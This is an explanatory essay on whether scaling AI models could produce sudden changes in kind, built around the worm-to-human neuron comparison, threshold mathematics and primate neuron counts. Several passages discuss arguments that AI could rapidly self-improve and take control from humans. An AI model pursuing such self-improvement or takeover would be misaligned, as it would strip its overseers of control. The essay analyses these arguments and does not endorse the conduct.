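# Can more AI capability become a different kind of capability? The worm-brain-to-human-brain argument

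## What does it mean to say that a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. The worm-brain-to-human-brain argument holds that if extra neurons are most of what separates a worm's mind from a human's, then making AI systems larger could quickly give them abilities of a kind they now lack. The argument matters most to people who fear that AI systems may one day take control from humans, because it gives them a reason to distrust a record of smooth progress.

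A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, depending on what it receives, sends a signal on. Neurons connect to each other at junctions called synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical junctions. With this nervous system, the worm crawls forwards and backwards, feeds, recoils from touch, and steers towards salt by comparing the concentration from one swing of its head to the next, but it doesn't talk or do geometry.

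The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and their results support an average between 61 and 73 billion. A human has about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm on the usual figure, and roughly 200 million to 330 million times as many across the whole range of estimates. The argument works equally well with any of these ratios.

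AI borrows some of its vocabulary from biology. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by certain weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the units of the perceptron, an early network, as "neurons only in spirit", since a real neuron is a living cell with DNA and organelles. A network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers. People often compare a parameter with a synapse, because both set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

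A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots are built on such models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past models, that predicts a language model's average prediction error from its number of parameters, amount of training data and training compute. It does not predict which tasks a model with that error will be able to do, and the worm argument starts from this gap.

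### The argument in five steps

1. Some brains differ mainly in scale.
2. The animals that have those brains differ in kind in what they can do.
3. Artificial neural networks resemble brains in whatever respect makes scale matter.
4. So making artificial networks larger can produce a change in kind in what they can do.
5. That change may be sudden, and it may be dangerous.

Much depends on the word "mainly" in step 1. Read strictly, step 1 is the scale-only premise, the claim that two brains differ in size and in nothing else that matters. If they also differ in wiring or in cell types, a critic can credit those differences with the new abilities, which weakens the inference to step 4. Step 4 is a modest claim because it is only about what *can* happen. A single good example would support it, and someone could accept it without knowing which ability will appear or at what size.

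The worm version seems to have no canonical text. The best documented similar argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting development of superhuman AI, make it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that human and chimpanzee brains are wired somewhat differently and that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex. But they hold that the main difference in gross anatomy is size, with human brains three or four times larger, and that humans have no special engineering module to explain why they reached the moon. They reason that if a modest enlargement did that for one lineage of apes, something similar can probably happen to AI. Stephen Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* compares humans with cats. A brain with the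 human number of neurons can support compositional language, and one with a cat's number apparently cannot, so Wolfram asks what might become possible with 100 trillion neurons, a thousand times his rough figure for humans.

Step 2 is safe if we compare humans with worms, because nobody doubts that humans can do things of a different kind from anything a worm does. But this comparison is a poor approximation to changing size and holding everything else fixed, since it involves a factor of 285 million and two animals whose lineages split hundreds of millions of years ago. Comparing humans with chimpanzees comes much closer, but step 2 is then easier to dispute, because there is a long tradition of denying that humans and apes differ in kind at all.

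### Degree and kind

Charles Darwin gave the classic denial in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". To illustrate the gap, he imagined an ape admitting that it could crack nuts with a stone but could not shape a stone into a tool, let alone solve a mathematical problem. He based his case on finding the beginnings of memory, curiosity, imitation and reason in other animals. In a later chapter, he used the same claim to argue against naturalists who wanted to place humans in a kingdom of their own, alongside those of animals and plants.

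Darwin also considered the powers that his opponents thought only humans had, such as abstraction and self-consciousness. He suggested that these might be by-products of other highly advanced faculties, and mainly of the long use of a developed language. This is very close to the worm argument, in which one animal can have an ability that another lacks even though everything underlying it differs only in degree.

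In *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), the philosopher Mortimer Adler says that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property the other lacks, as with a triangle, which has angles, and a circle, which has none. Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" when an underlying difference in degree causes it, and "radical" when no difference in degree accounts for it. His example of a superficial difference is ice, water and steam. A person can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but the three differ only in the motion of the same molecules.

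"Superficial" is an unfortunate word, since differences like the one between ice and water can matter a good deal. But a defender of the worm argument wants exactly this category. Adler conceded that the gulf between human and animal behaviour might turn out to be superficial in this sense, produced by a larger and more complex brain, but he didn't believe it. He held that only humans have concepts, that concepts are universal while everything physical is particular, and that a brain therefore cannot produce conceptual thought. If he was right, no number of extra neurons would produce it, and step 4 would lose its biological support.

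Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, found this last inference unconvincing. She replied that a brain can think about a universal through particular physical states, just as a speaker uses particular sounds to utter a word that is an abstract type. She also reported that Adler was willing to let the Turing test count against him. If a machine could converse in ordinary language as plausibly as a person, he would have to reexamine his premises. Language models are now fluent enough that he may have to.

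Her other objection, which applies to both sides, is that Adler's definition makes differences in kind too easy to find. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. By the same standard, a language model that can multiply four-digit numbers differs in kind from one that cannot, though few people would worry about that difference. She also noticed that some differences in kind seem to depend on the description used. For example, temperature isn't defined for a single molecule, which is different from the molecule lacking a temperature.

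The study of complex systems has a stricter standard, which the physicist Philip Anderson summed up in 1972 as "more is different". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as occurring when a system of many parts has new higher-level properties that can be described with far fewer variables than the parts themselves require. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules. By this standard, a new score on a test is weak evidence of a change in kind. Researchers would also have to show that a new and simpler description now accounts for the system's behaviour.

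The "amount" half of the question is also difficult. Neurons, parameters and FLOP can be counted, but capability is less obviously a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that a system's results on one sort of task reveal how broad its abilities are. On that view, neither an excellent IQ test score nor a silly mistake shows whether a system has broad ability. If this is right, "larger" still has a single meaning, but "more capable" may not when a system improves in one area and stays the same in another.

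### Ability, speed and consequence

Even with the definitions settled, people who call a change "qualitative" may mean any of several things.

People who say this may mean that a gradual change produces a new *ability*. For example, a child who could not swim in June can swim in August after gradual practice.

People who say this may mean that the *speed* of progress changes abruptly. For example, a teenager who has been growing five centimetres a year might grow ten the next year. The teenager is still only getting taller, but a forecast based on the earlier years would have been too low.

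Or they may mean a change of *consequence*. A river that rises a steady two centimetres an hour will flood a town once it passes the top of the levee, even though the water has no new properties and is rising no faster than before.

Any of these can happen without the others, and arguments about AI often shift between them. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that small improvements in ancestral brains opened a giant gap "quite quickly", they combine a claim about ability with a claim about speed. Elsewhere they keep the two apart, and describe a large change in consequences with no great break in the measured trend. They note that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots) was only a modest improvement on its rivals, even though AI became far more useful in practice.

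### Why step 4 does not entail step 5

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, the change may not be sudden. In his 2022 essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. His examples include uranium, where enough of it in one place abruptly starts a chain reaction, and specialization, where the change is more continuous. A hamlet has no violin repairer and a large city has several, but no one could name the resident whose arrival made the difference.

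Many curves can run through two points, the worm and the human. As an invented example, suppose the chance of success at some task is 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of neurons, m is the midpoint between worm and human on that scale (about five million neurons), and k sets the steepness.

| Steepness | Worm succeeds | Human succeeds | Growth in neurons needed to go from 10% to 90% |
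|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.4% | 98.6% | about 25,000-fold |
| k = 10 | almost never | almost always | less than threefold |

In both the steep and the gentle case, worms lack the ability and humans have it. The ability develops within an increase smaller than the one between chimpanzee and human brains in the steep case, and over more than four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the gentle case. Comparing only worms and humans can't reveal this difference, so one has to look at animals in between or at the mechanism.

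How sudden a change looks also depends on how fast size grows, so a change that is gradual with respect to size can still seem abrupt over time. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. An increase that large across the middle of the gentle curve would raise success from 26% to 74%, and users who saw only the two finished models would see a sudden improvement. In evolution, by contrast, a lineage could take many thousands of years to cross even a sharp threshold in brain size.

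We can't tell whether a new ability is dangerous from how suddenly it appears. Yudkowsky and Soares say their prediction of catastrophe doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses humans. They see a possible threshold as a reason to act early.

### Drawing the line in advance

One objection to this vocabulary is that the label "qualitative" can't help anyone predict the consequences of a change if people only apply it after seeing them. We can easily say today that human language differs in kind from the calls of apes, because we have seen its results. But suppose an observer two million years ago saw one line of apes with somewhat better signals than its neighbours. It is much harder to say what that observer should have identified as the beginning of something new.

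The objection applies to confident believers, who cannot say which increase in an AI system will be the important one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that, for all they know, the missing ingredient is a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. But the objection applies equally to anyone who dismisses an AI's advantages as "merely" more speed or more working memory, because somewhat better signals would also have sounded like a mere difference of degree.

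Some sceptics accept that humans crossed a line that chimpanzees did not, but deny that there is another line further up. They hold that human language and reasoning are universal, so a human with enough time and paper can write down and work through anything that any mind can think. A larger AI would then reach the same thoughts sooner, but would never have a new kind of thought. However, universality is always relative to some domain. A notation that can express every whole number may be unable to express one half, and people who had never thought of fractions would not notice anything missing. Even if the sceptics are right, they have ruled out only a new kind of ability. A system that finished in a week the mathematics that would take humans three centuries would have no thoughts closed to us, but it would still be much faster, and having the results so early could have consequences of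 its own.

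## How can a small increase produce a large change in behaviour?

The invented success curve for worms and humans could be steep or gentle, because it came with no explanation of why extra neurons help. Physicists and mathematicians have such explanations for other systems. Four are relevant to the worm argument: those for chain reactions, random networks, tasks with many steps, and contests. In each case, a small difference has a large effect because it acts repeatedly.

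### Chain reactions

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. A pile of uranium that starts with N neutrons has about N × k^g neutrons after g generations.

Suppose two nuclear piles each start with 100 neutrons, and each generation has on average k times as many neutrons as the one before. After ten generations, the pile with k = 0.99 has about 90 neutrons and the pile with k = 1.01 has about 110, so the two look much alike. After 1,000 generations, the first pile has an average of about 0.004 neutrons, so its reaction has almost certainly died out, while the second has about 2 million.

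In this formula, the count after 1,000 generations changes smoothly as k rises from 0.99 to 1.01. But the eventual outcome changes abruptly at k = 1, because a reaction below that value dies away and a reaction above it grows until it runs out of fuel or destroys the pile.

Anyone who knows the formula and can calculate k can predict this jump, as Enrico Fermi did in 1942 with Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium. Yudkowsky recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) that Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, his team withdrew the last control rod, which was covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, in steps. After each early step the radiation rose and levelled off, once at a point Fermi had indicated on the graph beforehand. Before the final step he announced that this time it would keep climbing. It doubled every two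 minutes for 28 minutes, at a k of 1.0006, and then he shut the pile down.

Someone who knew no nuclear physics but recorded the pile's neutron level during the early steps would also have had a warning, because the level rose faster and faster as k approached 1. A pile has a constant trickle of new neutrons from atoms that split on their own. Below k = 1, each of these neutrons starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons before it dies out, so the level settles at that multiple of the trickle. The multiple is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

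*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same *If Anyone Builds It* online supplement as Yudkowsky and Soares's page on thresholds, describes a more dangerous threshold only 0.65% above k = 1. A few neutrons are released late, by the decay of fission products, and just above k = 1 the reaction can grow only as fast as these delayed neutrons allow. Past the second threshold, the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, can sustain the reaction by themselves, and it explodes. Fermi knew this and stopped well short of the second threshold. But a formula can give the wrong answer if it leaves out something that contributes to the reaction. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb, thought that the lithium-7 in its fuel was inert, but it reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected.

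### Turing's minds and von Neumann's machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles while discussing the objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. An idea put into a machine might cause a brief disturbance that dies away, as a neutron does when it enters a pile below critical size. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical" in this way and respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and may build a whole theory out of one idea. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical". He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

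Turing's comparison doesn't fit the worm argument well, because he put human minds on both sides of the line. Human brains are all roughly the same size, so something other than size must decide which side a mind is on. He also claimed very little for the comparison, classing it among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

The mathematician John von Neumann connected a threshold to size more directly in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since a machine that builds another must contain a description of it and the means of carrying that description out. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over the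 course of evolution their descendants have become far more elaborate. He concluded that there is a "critical size" below which machines can make only simpler machines, and above which the process can become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex than itself.

In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann describes a design for a machine that could cross the threshold. One component builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Another copies the instructions. A controller runs these two in order and puts the copied instructions into the new machine. If the instructions describe all three components, the machine produces a working replica of itself. The instructions can also describe an extra part, and an error in that description changes the part without stopping the replica from reproducing, so variations can accumulate. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann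 and Natural Selection* argues that the threshold he cared about was this ability to accumulate variations, since crystals can also replicate but don't grow in complexity.

Self-reproduction is an entirely new ability, but it comes from having the right components in the right arrangement. Size matters only because those components need a certain number of parts, and a larger collection of parts without a copier still could not reproduce. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate and that the whole claim would remain vague until someone defined "complication" correctly. He was confident that a threshold existed but could not say where it was, which is roughly the position of people who now expect one in AI.

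### Connections in a random network

Suppose we join random pairs from a very large number of points until each point has c links on average. Let S be the share of points in the largest connected cluster. A point is outside this cluster only if none of its links leads into it, and the chance of that is e^(−cS), where e is about 2.718. The share outside is also 1 − S, so S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows with a graph when another solution exists. The line y = S and the curve y = 1 − e^(−cS) both start at zero. The curve starts with slope c and then bends downwards, so it can meet the line again only if c is greater than 1. Below that value, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points. Its share is about 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2.

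This is another chain reaction. Someone exploring the network from one point finds, on average, c further links at each new point they reach. The exploration soon ends if c is below 1, but may continue almost indefinitely if c is above 1.

The size of the largest cluster changes continuously with the average number of links. Just above c = 1, the cluster's share of all the points is about 2(c − 1), so it grows steadily from zero. The curve bends sharply but has no gap, and anyone who knows the equation can predict exactly where the bend will be. Still, the network has gained a new ability, because a message can now travel among a sizeable share of all the points. McKenzie (2025) uses this kind of novelty to define emergence in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient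 for novelty.

A network's behaviour depends on more than its average number of links. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes experiments on maps of the internet in which removing points at random had almost no effect on communication, but removing the best-connected few per cent destroyed nearly all of it. Counting neurons or parameters alone would not reveal a difference like that.

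### Steep curves and true jumps

In mathematics, an outcome is discontinuous at some value of the input if arbitrarily small steps from that value can change the outcome by at least some fixed amount. On a steep but continuous curve, a small enough step always has a small effect. People who forecast AI progress use "discontinuity" more loosely, for a jump well above the previous trend. A steep but continuous curve can easily produce such a jump.

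A steep curve can be hard to tell from a true jump, even in a system whose rules are completely known. In 2009 Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer slightly changed the rules for building a random network so that the large cluster formed later. It then formed so abruptly that researchers called the transition "explosive" and at first considered it discontinuous, as Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues (2014) recount in *Explosive Percolation*.

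They were wrong, at least about networks of this type. Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) analysed a simple version in *Explosive Percolation Transition Is Actually Continuous* and found that the cluster grows as the distance past the threshold raised to the power of about 0.0555. In the ordinary random network the power is 1. So at one millionth past the threshold, the ordinary cluster has about two millionths of the points, while the explosive one, leaving out a constant factor, already has almost half. To see the explosive cluster when it has only a tenth of the points, a researcher would have to stop within about a billionth of a billionth of the threshold, and no simulation has enough points for that. *Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition* (2011) reached the same conclusion by tracking how the transition changed with the size of the network.

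Philip Anderson held in *More Is Different* (1972) that phase transitions, such as freezing, are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A glass of water has so many molecules that the difference doesn't matter in practice. But every brain and AI model is finite, so even if one went through something like a phase transition, a close enough look would show a steep curve rather than a sudden jump.

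Anderson's opening example shows how little it may matter in practice that molecules obey the same laws. An ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. By Anderson's account, a similar molecule twice as heavy inverts a tenth as often. A heavier one should invert in theory, but nobody has observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, so it keeps its left-handed or right-handed form.

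Anderson mainly argued against the idea that someone who knows the laws of the parts can work out the behaviour of the whole. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it. This makes it less reassuring that a jump is predictable to anyone who knows the formula, because the useful formula describes the whole system, and people may find it only long after they have seen the jump. Anderson also cautioned that there might be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in simple physics and the way it arises in biology and culture.

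### Tasks in which every step has to work

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is p^n.

| Success at each step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

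This formula has no critical value. The chance of completing the whole task rises smoothly with p, the chance of success at each step, but for 50 steps nearly all of the rise comes after p = 0.9. A tester who looked only at finished 50-step tasks would see almost no improvement as p went from 0.5 to 0.9, then a large improvement as p approached 1. The tester could have predicted this by measuring p and knowing n, the number of steps. The same arithmetic may explain some of the jumps that researchers have measured in language models. The table also shows that a system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do tasks about ten times as long, so there is no single point at which it becomes "reliable".

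Real steps are rarely independent, and a worker who notices a mistake can often correct it. Von Neumann pointed out in the Illinois lectures that the computers of his day stopped at a single error so that an engineer could find the fault, while organisms carry on despite many errors. He thought organisms probably needed an ability to watch and reorganize themselves to do this. If a worker gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and then catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate per step rises to 0.99. By the formula, success at a 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to 61%, with no improvement in first attempts.

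The same multiplication applies when the requirements are different abilities. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that humans may have crossed their threshold when a mixture of factors had each become good enough. Suppose that success needs ten abilities, and that nine of them work 99% of the time while the tenth works 5% of the time. The overall success rate is slightly less than 5%. If the tenth ability improves to 95%, the overall rate rises to 87%. Someone watching only the results would credit only the tenth ability and miss years of progress in the others. To predict the jump, they would need a complete list of the requirements, and nobody has one for human intelligence.

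### Contests

Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The expected score is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200, 91% for 400 and 99% for 800.

A player's chance of winning a game also rises gradually with rating, by at most about a seventh of a percentage point per rating point. But rivals often play many games, and the overall winner may take the whole prize. If we ignore draws, a player with a 200-point lead wins a best-of-eleven match about 97% of the time. A player who moves from 200 points behind to 200 points ahead goes from almost always losing such matches to almost always winning them, perhaps without learning any new kind of move. In longer matches a smaller lead is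 enough. A 100-point lead wins a best-of-101 match more than 99% of the time. The change would be truly discontinuous only in an endless match, where the slightest lead would guarantee victory.

Anyone who knows both ratings can predict these results. But ratings come from the results of earlier games, so a newcomer has no rating, and the formula can't convert extra neurons or training compute into rating points. The game can also limit the advantage. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is vastly more intelligent.

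### The fission pile in the debate about AI

Yudkowsky told the story of Fermi's pile in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI systems will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky argued that a person who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have made a terrible mistake, because a k of 1.0006 is enormously different from a k of 0.9994. He called the analogy with self-improving AI "inexact" because neutrons do the same thing in every generation, whereas nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

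Some readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* were not persuaded. One pointed out that Fermi had a powerful model that gave a precise prediction, and complained that Yudkowsky was only warning in general terms that other people's models might fail. Another replied that Hanson had not matched Fermi either, because he had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that would give numbers. The second reader seems to have been right about both Hanson and Yudkowsky.

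Yudkowsky and Soares now say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, and they regard this as a reason for more worry. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* they imagine scientists who don't understand why their bricks get hot when stacked together. One character argues that if the experts can't agree where the danger begins, everyone should stop adding bricks. This is good advice about the bricks, because the jump in heat when they are stacked is evidence of a process that feeds itself. But not knowing where a threshold lies isn't evidence that one exists, so the argument about AI needs its own evidence of such a process, perhaps from measurements of how much AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

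To apply any of the four formulas to intelligence, someone would have to identify what corresponds to k, c, p or D and show that it rises as a brain or an AI model gets larger. They would also have to show that it is now in the range where small increases matter, since each curve has long stretches where they don't. In the random network, 10% more links take the largest cluster from almost nothing to 18% of the points if c starts at 1, but only from 94% to 96% if c starts at 3. There is no agreed candidate for such a quantity in intelligence, so the formulas show that a threshold is possible, but not whether intelligence has one.

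## Do worm, chimpanzee and human brains differ only in scale?

A physicist can add a layer to a nuclear pile without changing anything else. Evolution never added neurons to brains this way, so finding out what extra neurons do means comparing animals that also differ in other ways.

### The worm's nervous system

Most *C. elegans* worms are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons. Males have 385, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*. Biologists can identify the same neuron in every hermaphrodite, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the connections are also much the same from animal to animal. Human brains don't match neuron for neuron like this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far fewer than one per neuron, so it can't specify each neuron individually. It can only provide general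 rules for growth, and chance and experience determine the rest.

Worm neurons also signal differently from human ones. Most human neurons communicate over a distance with spikes, brief electrical pulses that happen in full or not at all. In most worm neurons, the voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of chemical transmitter the neuron releases changes with it. A smooth signal fades with distance, but it doesn't have far to travel in a worm only a millimetre long. The worm lacks the genes for the sodium channels that human neurons use to make spikes, though a few of its neurons make spikes with calcium instead.

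The worm can still learn. If an experimenter taps its dish repeatedly, it stops recoiling. It also learns to avoid a temperature at which it has starved and the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. Darwin based his case for a difference of degree on rudimentary abilities like these, which evidently need very few neurons.

Worm and human brains also share much of their chemistry. Worm neurons use acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine and serotonin as transmitters, as human neurons do, and many of their potassium and calcium channels belong to the same families as ours. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a network in which neurons connected to the same neuron are often connected to each other, yet a signal can get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps. Some neurons are hubs with far more connections than the rest. Human brain networks have these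 features, but so do social networks and the internet, so the similarity is weak evidence that worms and humans think in similar ways.

The worm lacks most of what people mean by a brain. Its main cluster of neurons is a ring around its throat. It has no cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which human planning and language depend, and no cerebellum, the structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement.

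Together, 285 million worms have as many neurons as a human brain, but they can't do what a human brain does. The neurons would also need to be connected to each other in a useful arrangement. The male worm shows this on a small scale. It has 27% more neurons than the hermaphrodite and can search for a mate and copulate, which the hermaphrodite can't do. But most of the extra neurons belong to mating circuits, and 83 more neurons elsewhere probably wouldn't have the same effect.

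### Why the wiring diagram has not predicted behaviour

Biologists had mapped nearly all of the worm's synapses by the 1980s, but *Novel Technological Advances* concludes that they still can't work out the worm's behaviour from the map. If a nervous system's size and wiring determined what it does, they should be able to by now.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the map neuron by neuron. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Then they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 6% of these pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response, and in many pairs with a direct connection on the map, the second neuron reliably failed to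 respond when the first was stimulated.

The team also simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs with a strong response in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but overall the simulation's predictions were worse than always guessing the average (R² below 0).

A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly each one acts or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. So Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs in the simulation to their measurements, without adding new connections. The match improved but was still poor. They then tested 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing certain signalling molecules outside synapses. These worms matched the diagram somewhat better than normal worms did, so the diagram is incomplete partly because it omits chemical signalling between neurons that no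 synapse connects. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this signalling and shows that it forms a dense network of its own.

Even the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, presumably because the worm's state and recent history had changed. The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilized and the genetic changes made them less active than usual. Models of smaller parts of the system have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control crawling. Without any input, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forwards, and earlier research found the same bias in the worm's own network.

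The premise that brains differ only in scale is clearly false for worms and humans. Its defenders can fairly reply that some of the differences follow from size. A large animal needs spikes because smooth signals would fade out along its nerves, and no genome could specify 86 billion neurons individually. But size alone doesn't turn a ring of neurons into a cortex, which took natural selection hundreds of millions of years. The worm comparison shows how far nervous systems can develop, but not how much of that development came from adding neurons.

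### Counting neurons in brain soup

Chimpanzees provide a much fairer test, but only if someone has counted the neurons properly. For decades, scientists said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the research behind that number and found none.

In 2005 she and Roberto Lent published a new way to count brain cells. A researcher weighs a piece of brain and grinds it up in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researcher adds a fluorescent dye that sticks to DNA, shakes the mixture until the nuclei spread evenly, counts those in a few small samples under a microscope, and multiplies up to the full volume. The researcher then uses an antibody that labels the nuclei of neurons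 to find what share of the cells are neurons.

The older approach, stereology, counts cells at sample points in thin slices of tissue. It works well with enough points, but neurons are much denser in some parts of the cortex than in others, so a small sample can easily misrepresent the whole. The soup avoids this problem because it has no dense or sparse parts. When researchers used both approaches on a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex, they got 658 million neurons from the soup and 695 million from the slices, according to *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*. However accurate the method, the usual human figure still rests on only four brains, all from men, in the study that Goriely examined.

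### The human brain as a large primate brain

A brain's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that a pig's brain weighs 68 grams and has 2.2 billion neurons, while a bonnet monkey's weighs 62 grams and has 3.8 billion. In most groups of mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger and more widely spaced ones, but this is largely untrue of primates. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) found that a primate brain 11 times larger than another has about 10 times as many neurons.

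Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give formulas in which the mass of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons raised to the power of 1.087 in primates and 1.576 in other mammals. So a species with ten times as many cortical neurons as a related species has a cortex about 12 times as heavy if it is a primate, and about 38 times as heavy if it isn't. A non-primate would need an enormous head to have as many cortical neurons as a human.

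Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", with about the number of neurons that any primate with a brain of that size would have. Another published formula, in which a primate brain with N neurons weighs e^(−21.061) × N^1.130 grams, predicts about 78 billion neurons for a human brain of 1,460 grams. This is close to the usual count of 86 billion, but the data behind the formula include the human count, so the agreement supports her claim less than it seems to.

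The cortex fits less well. A similar formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate with a brain as heavy as ours, but humans have 16.3 billion, a third fewer. "About the number expected" is therefore a loose description. Because the human count is below the prediction, the mismatch doesn't support the view that humans have an exceptional cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the human ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the brainstem and its neighbouring structures is as expected for a primate, and isn't the highest among primates.

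The whole-brain formula gives about 28 billion neurons for a 449-gram chimpanzee brain. This figure is calculated, not counted, but it agrees with the estimate in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* reports a count of 3.7 billion neurons in half of one chimpanzee's neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, which implies 7.4 billion in both halves. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that the chimpanzee cortex has 6 to 7 billion neurons. On these figures, humans have between two and three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

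Even this ratio is uncertain, because humans vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The lowest count for a single person was 7.2 billion, about the same as for the chimpanzee. If both counts are right, a person can have a human mind with a chimpanzee's number of cortical neurons. But the studies used different methods and included only one chimpanzee, so this is only weak evidence.

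### What changed besides the number of neurons

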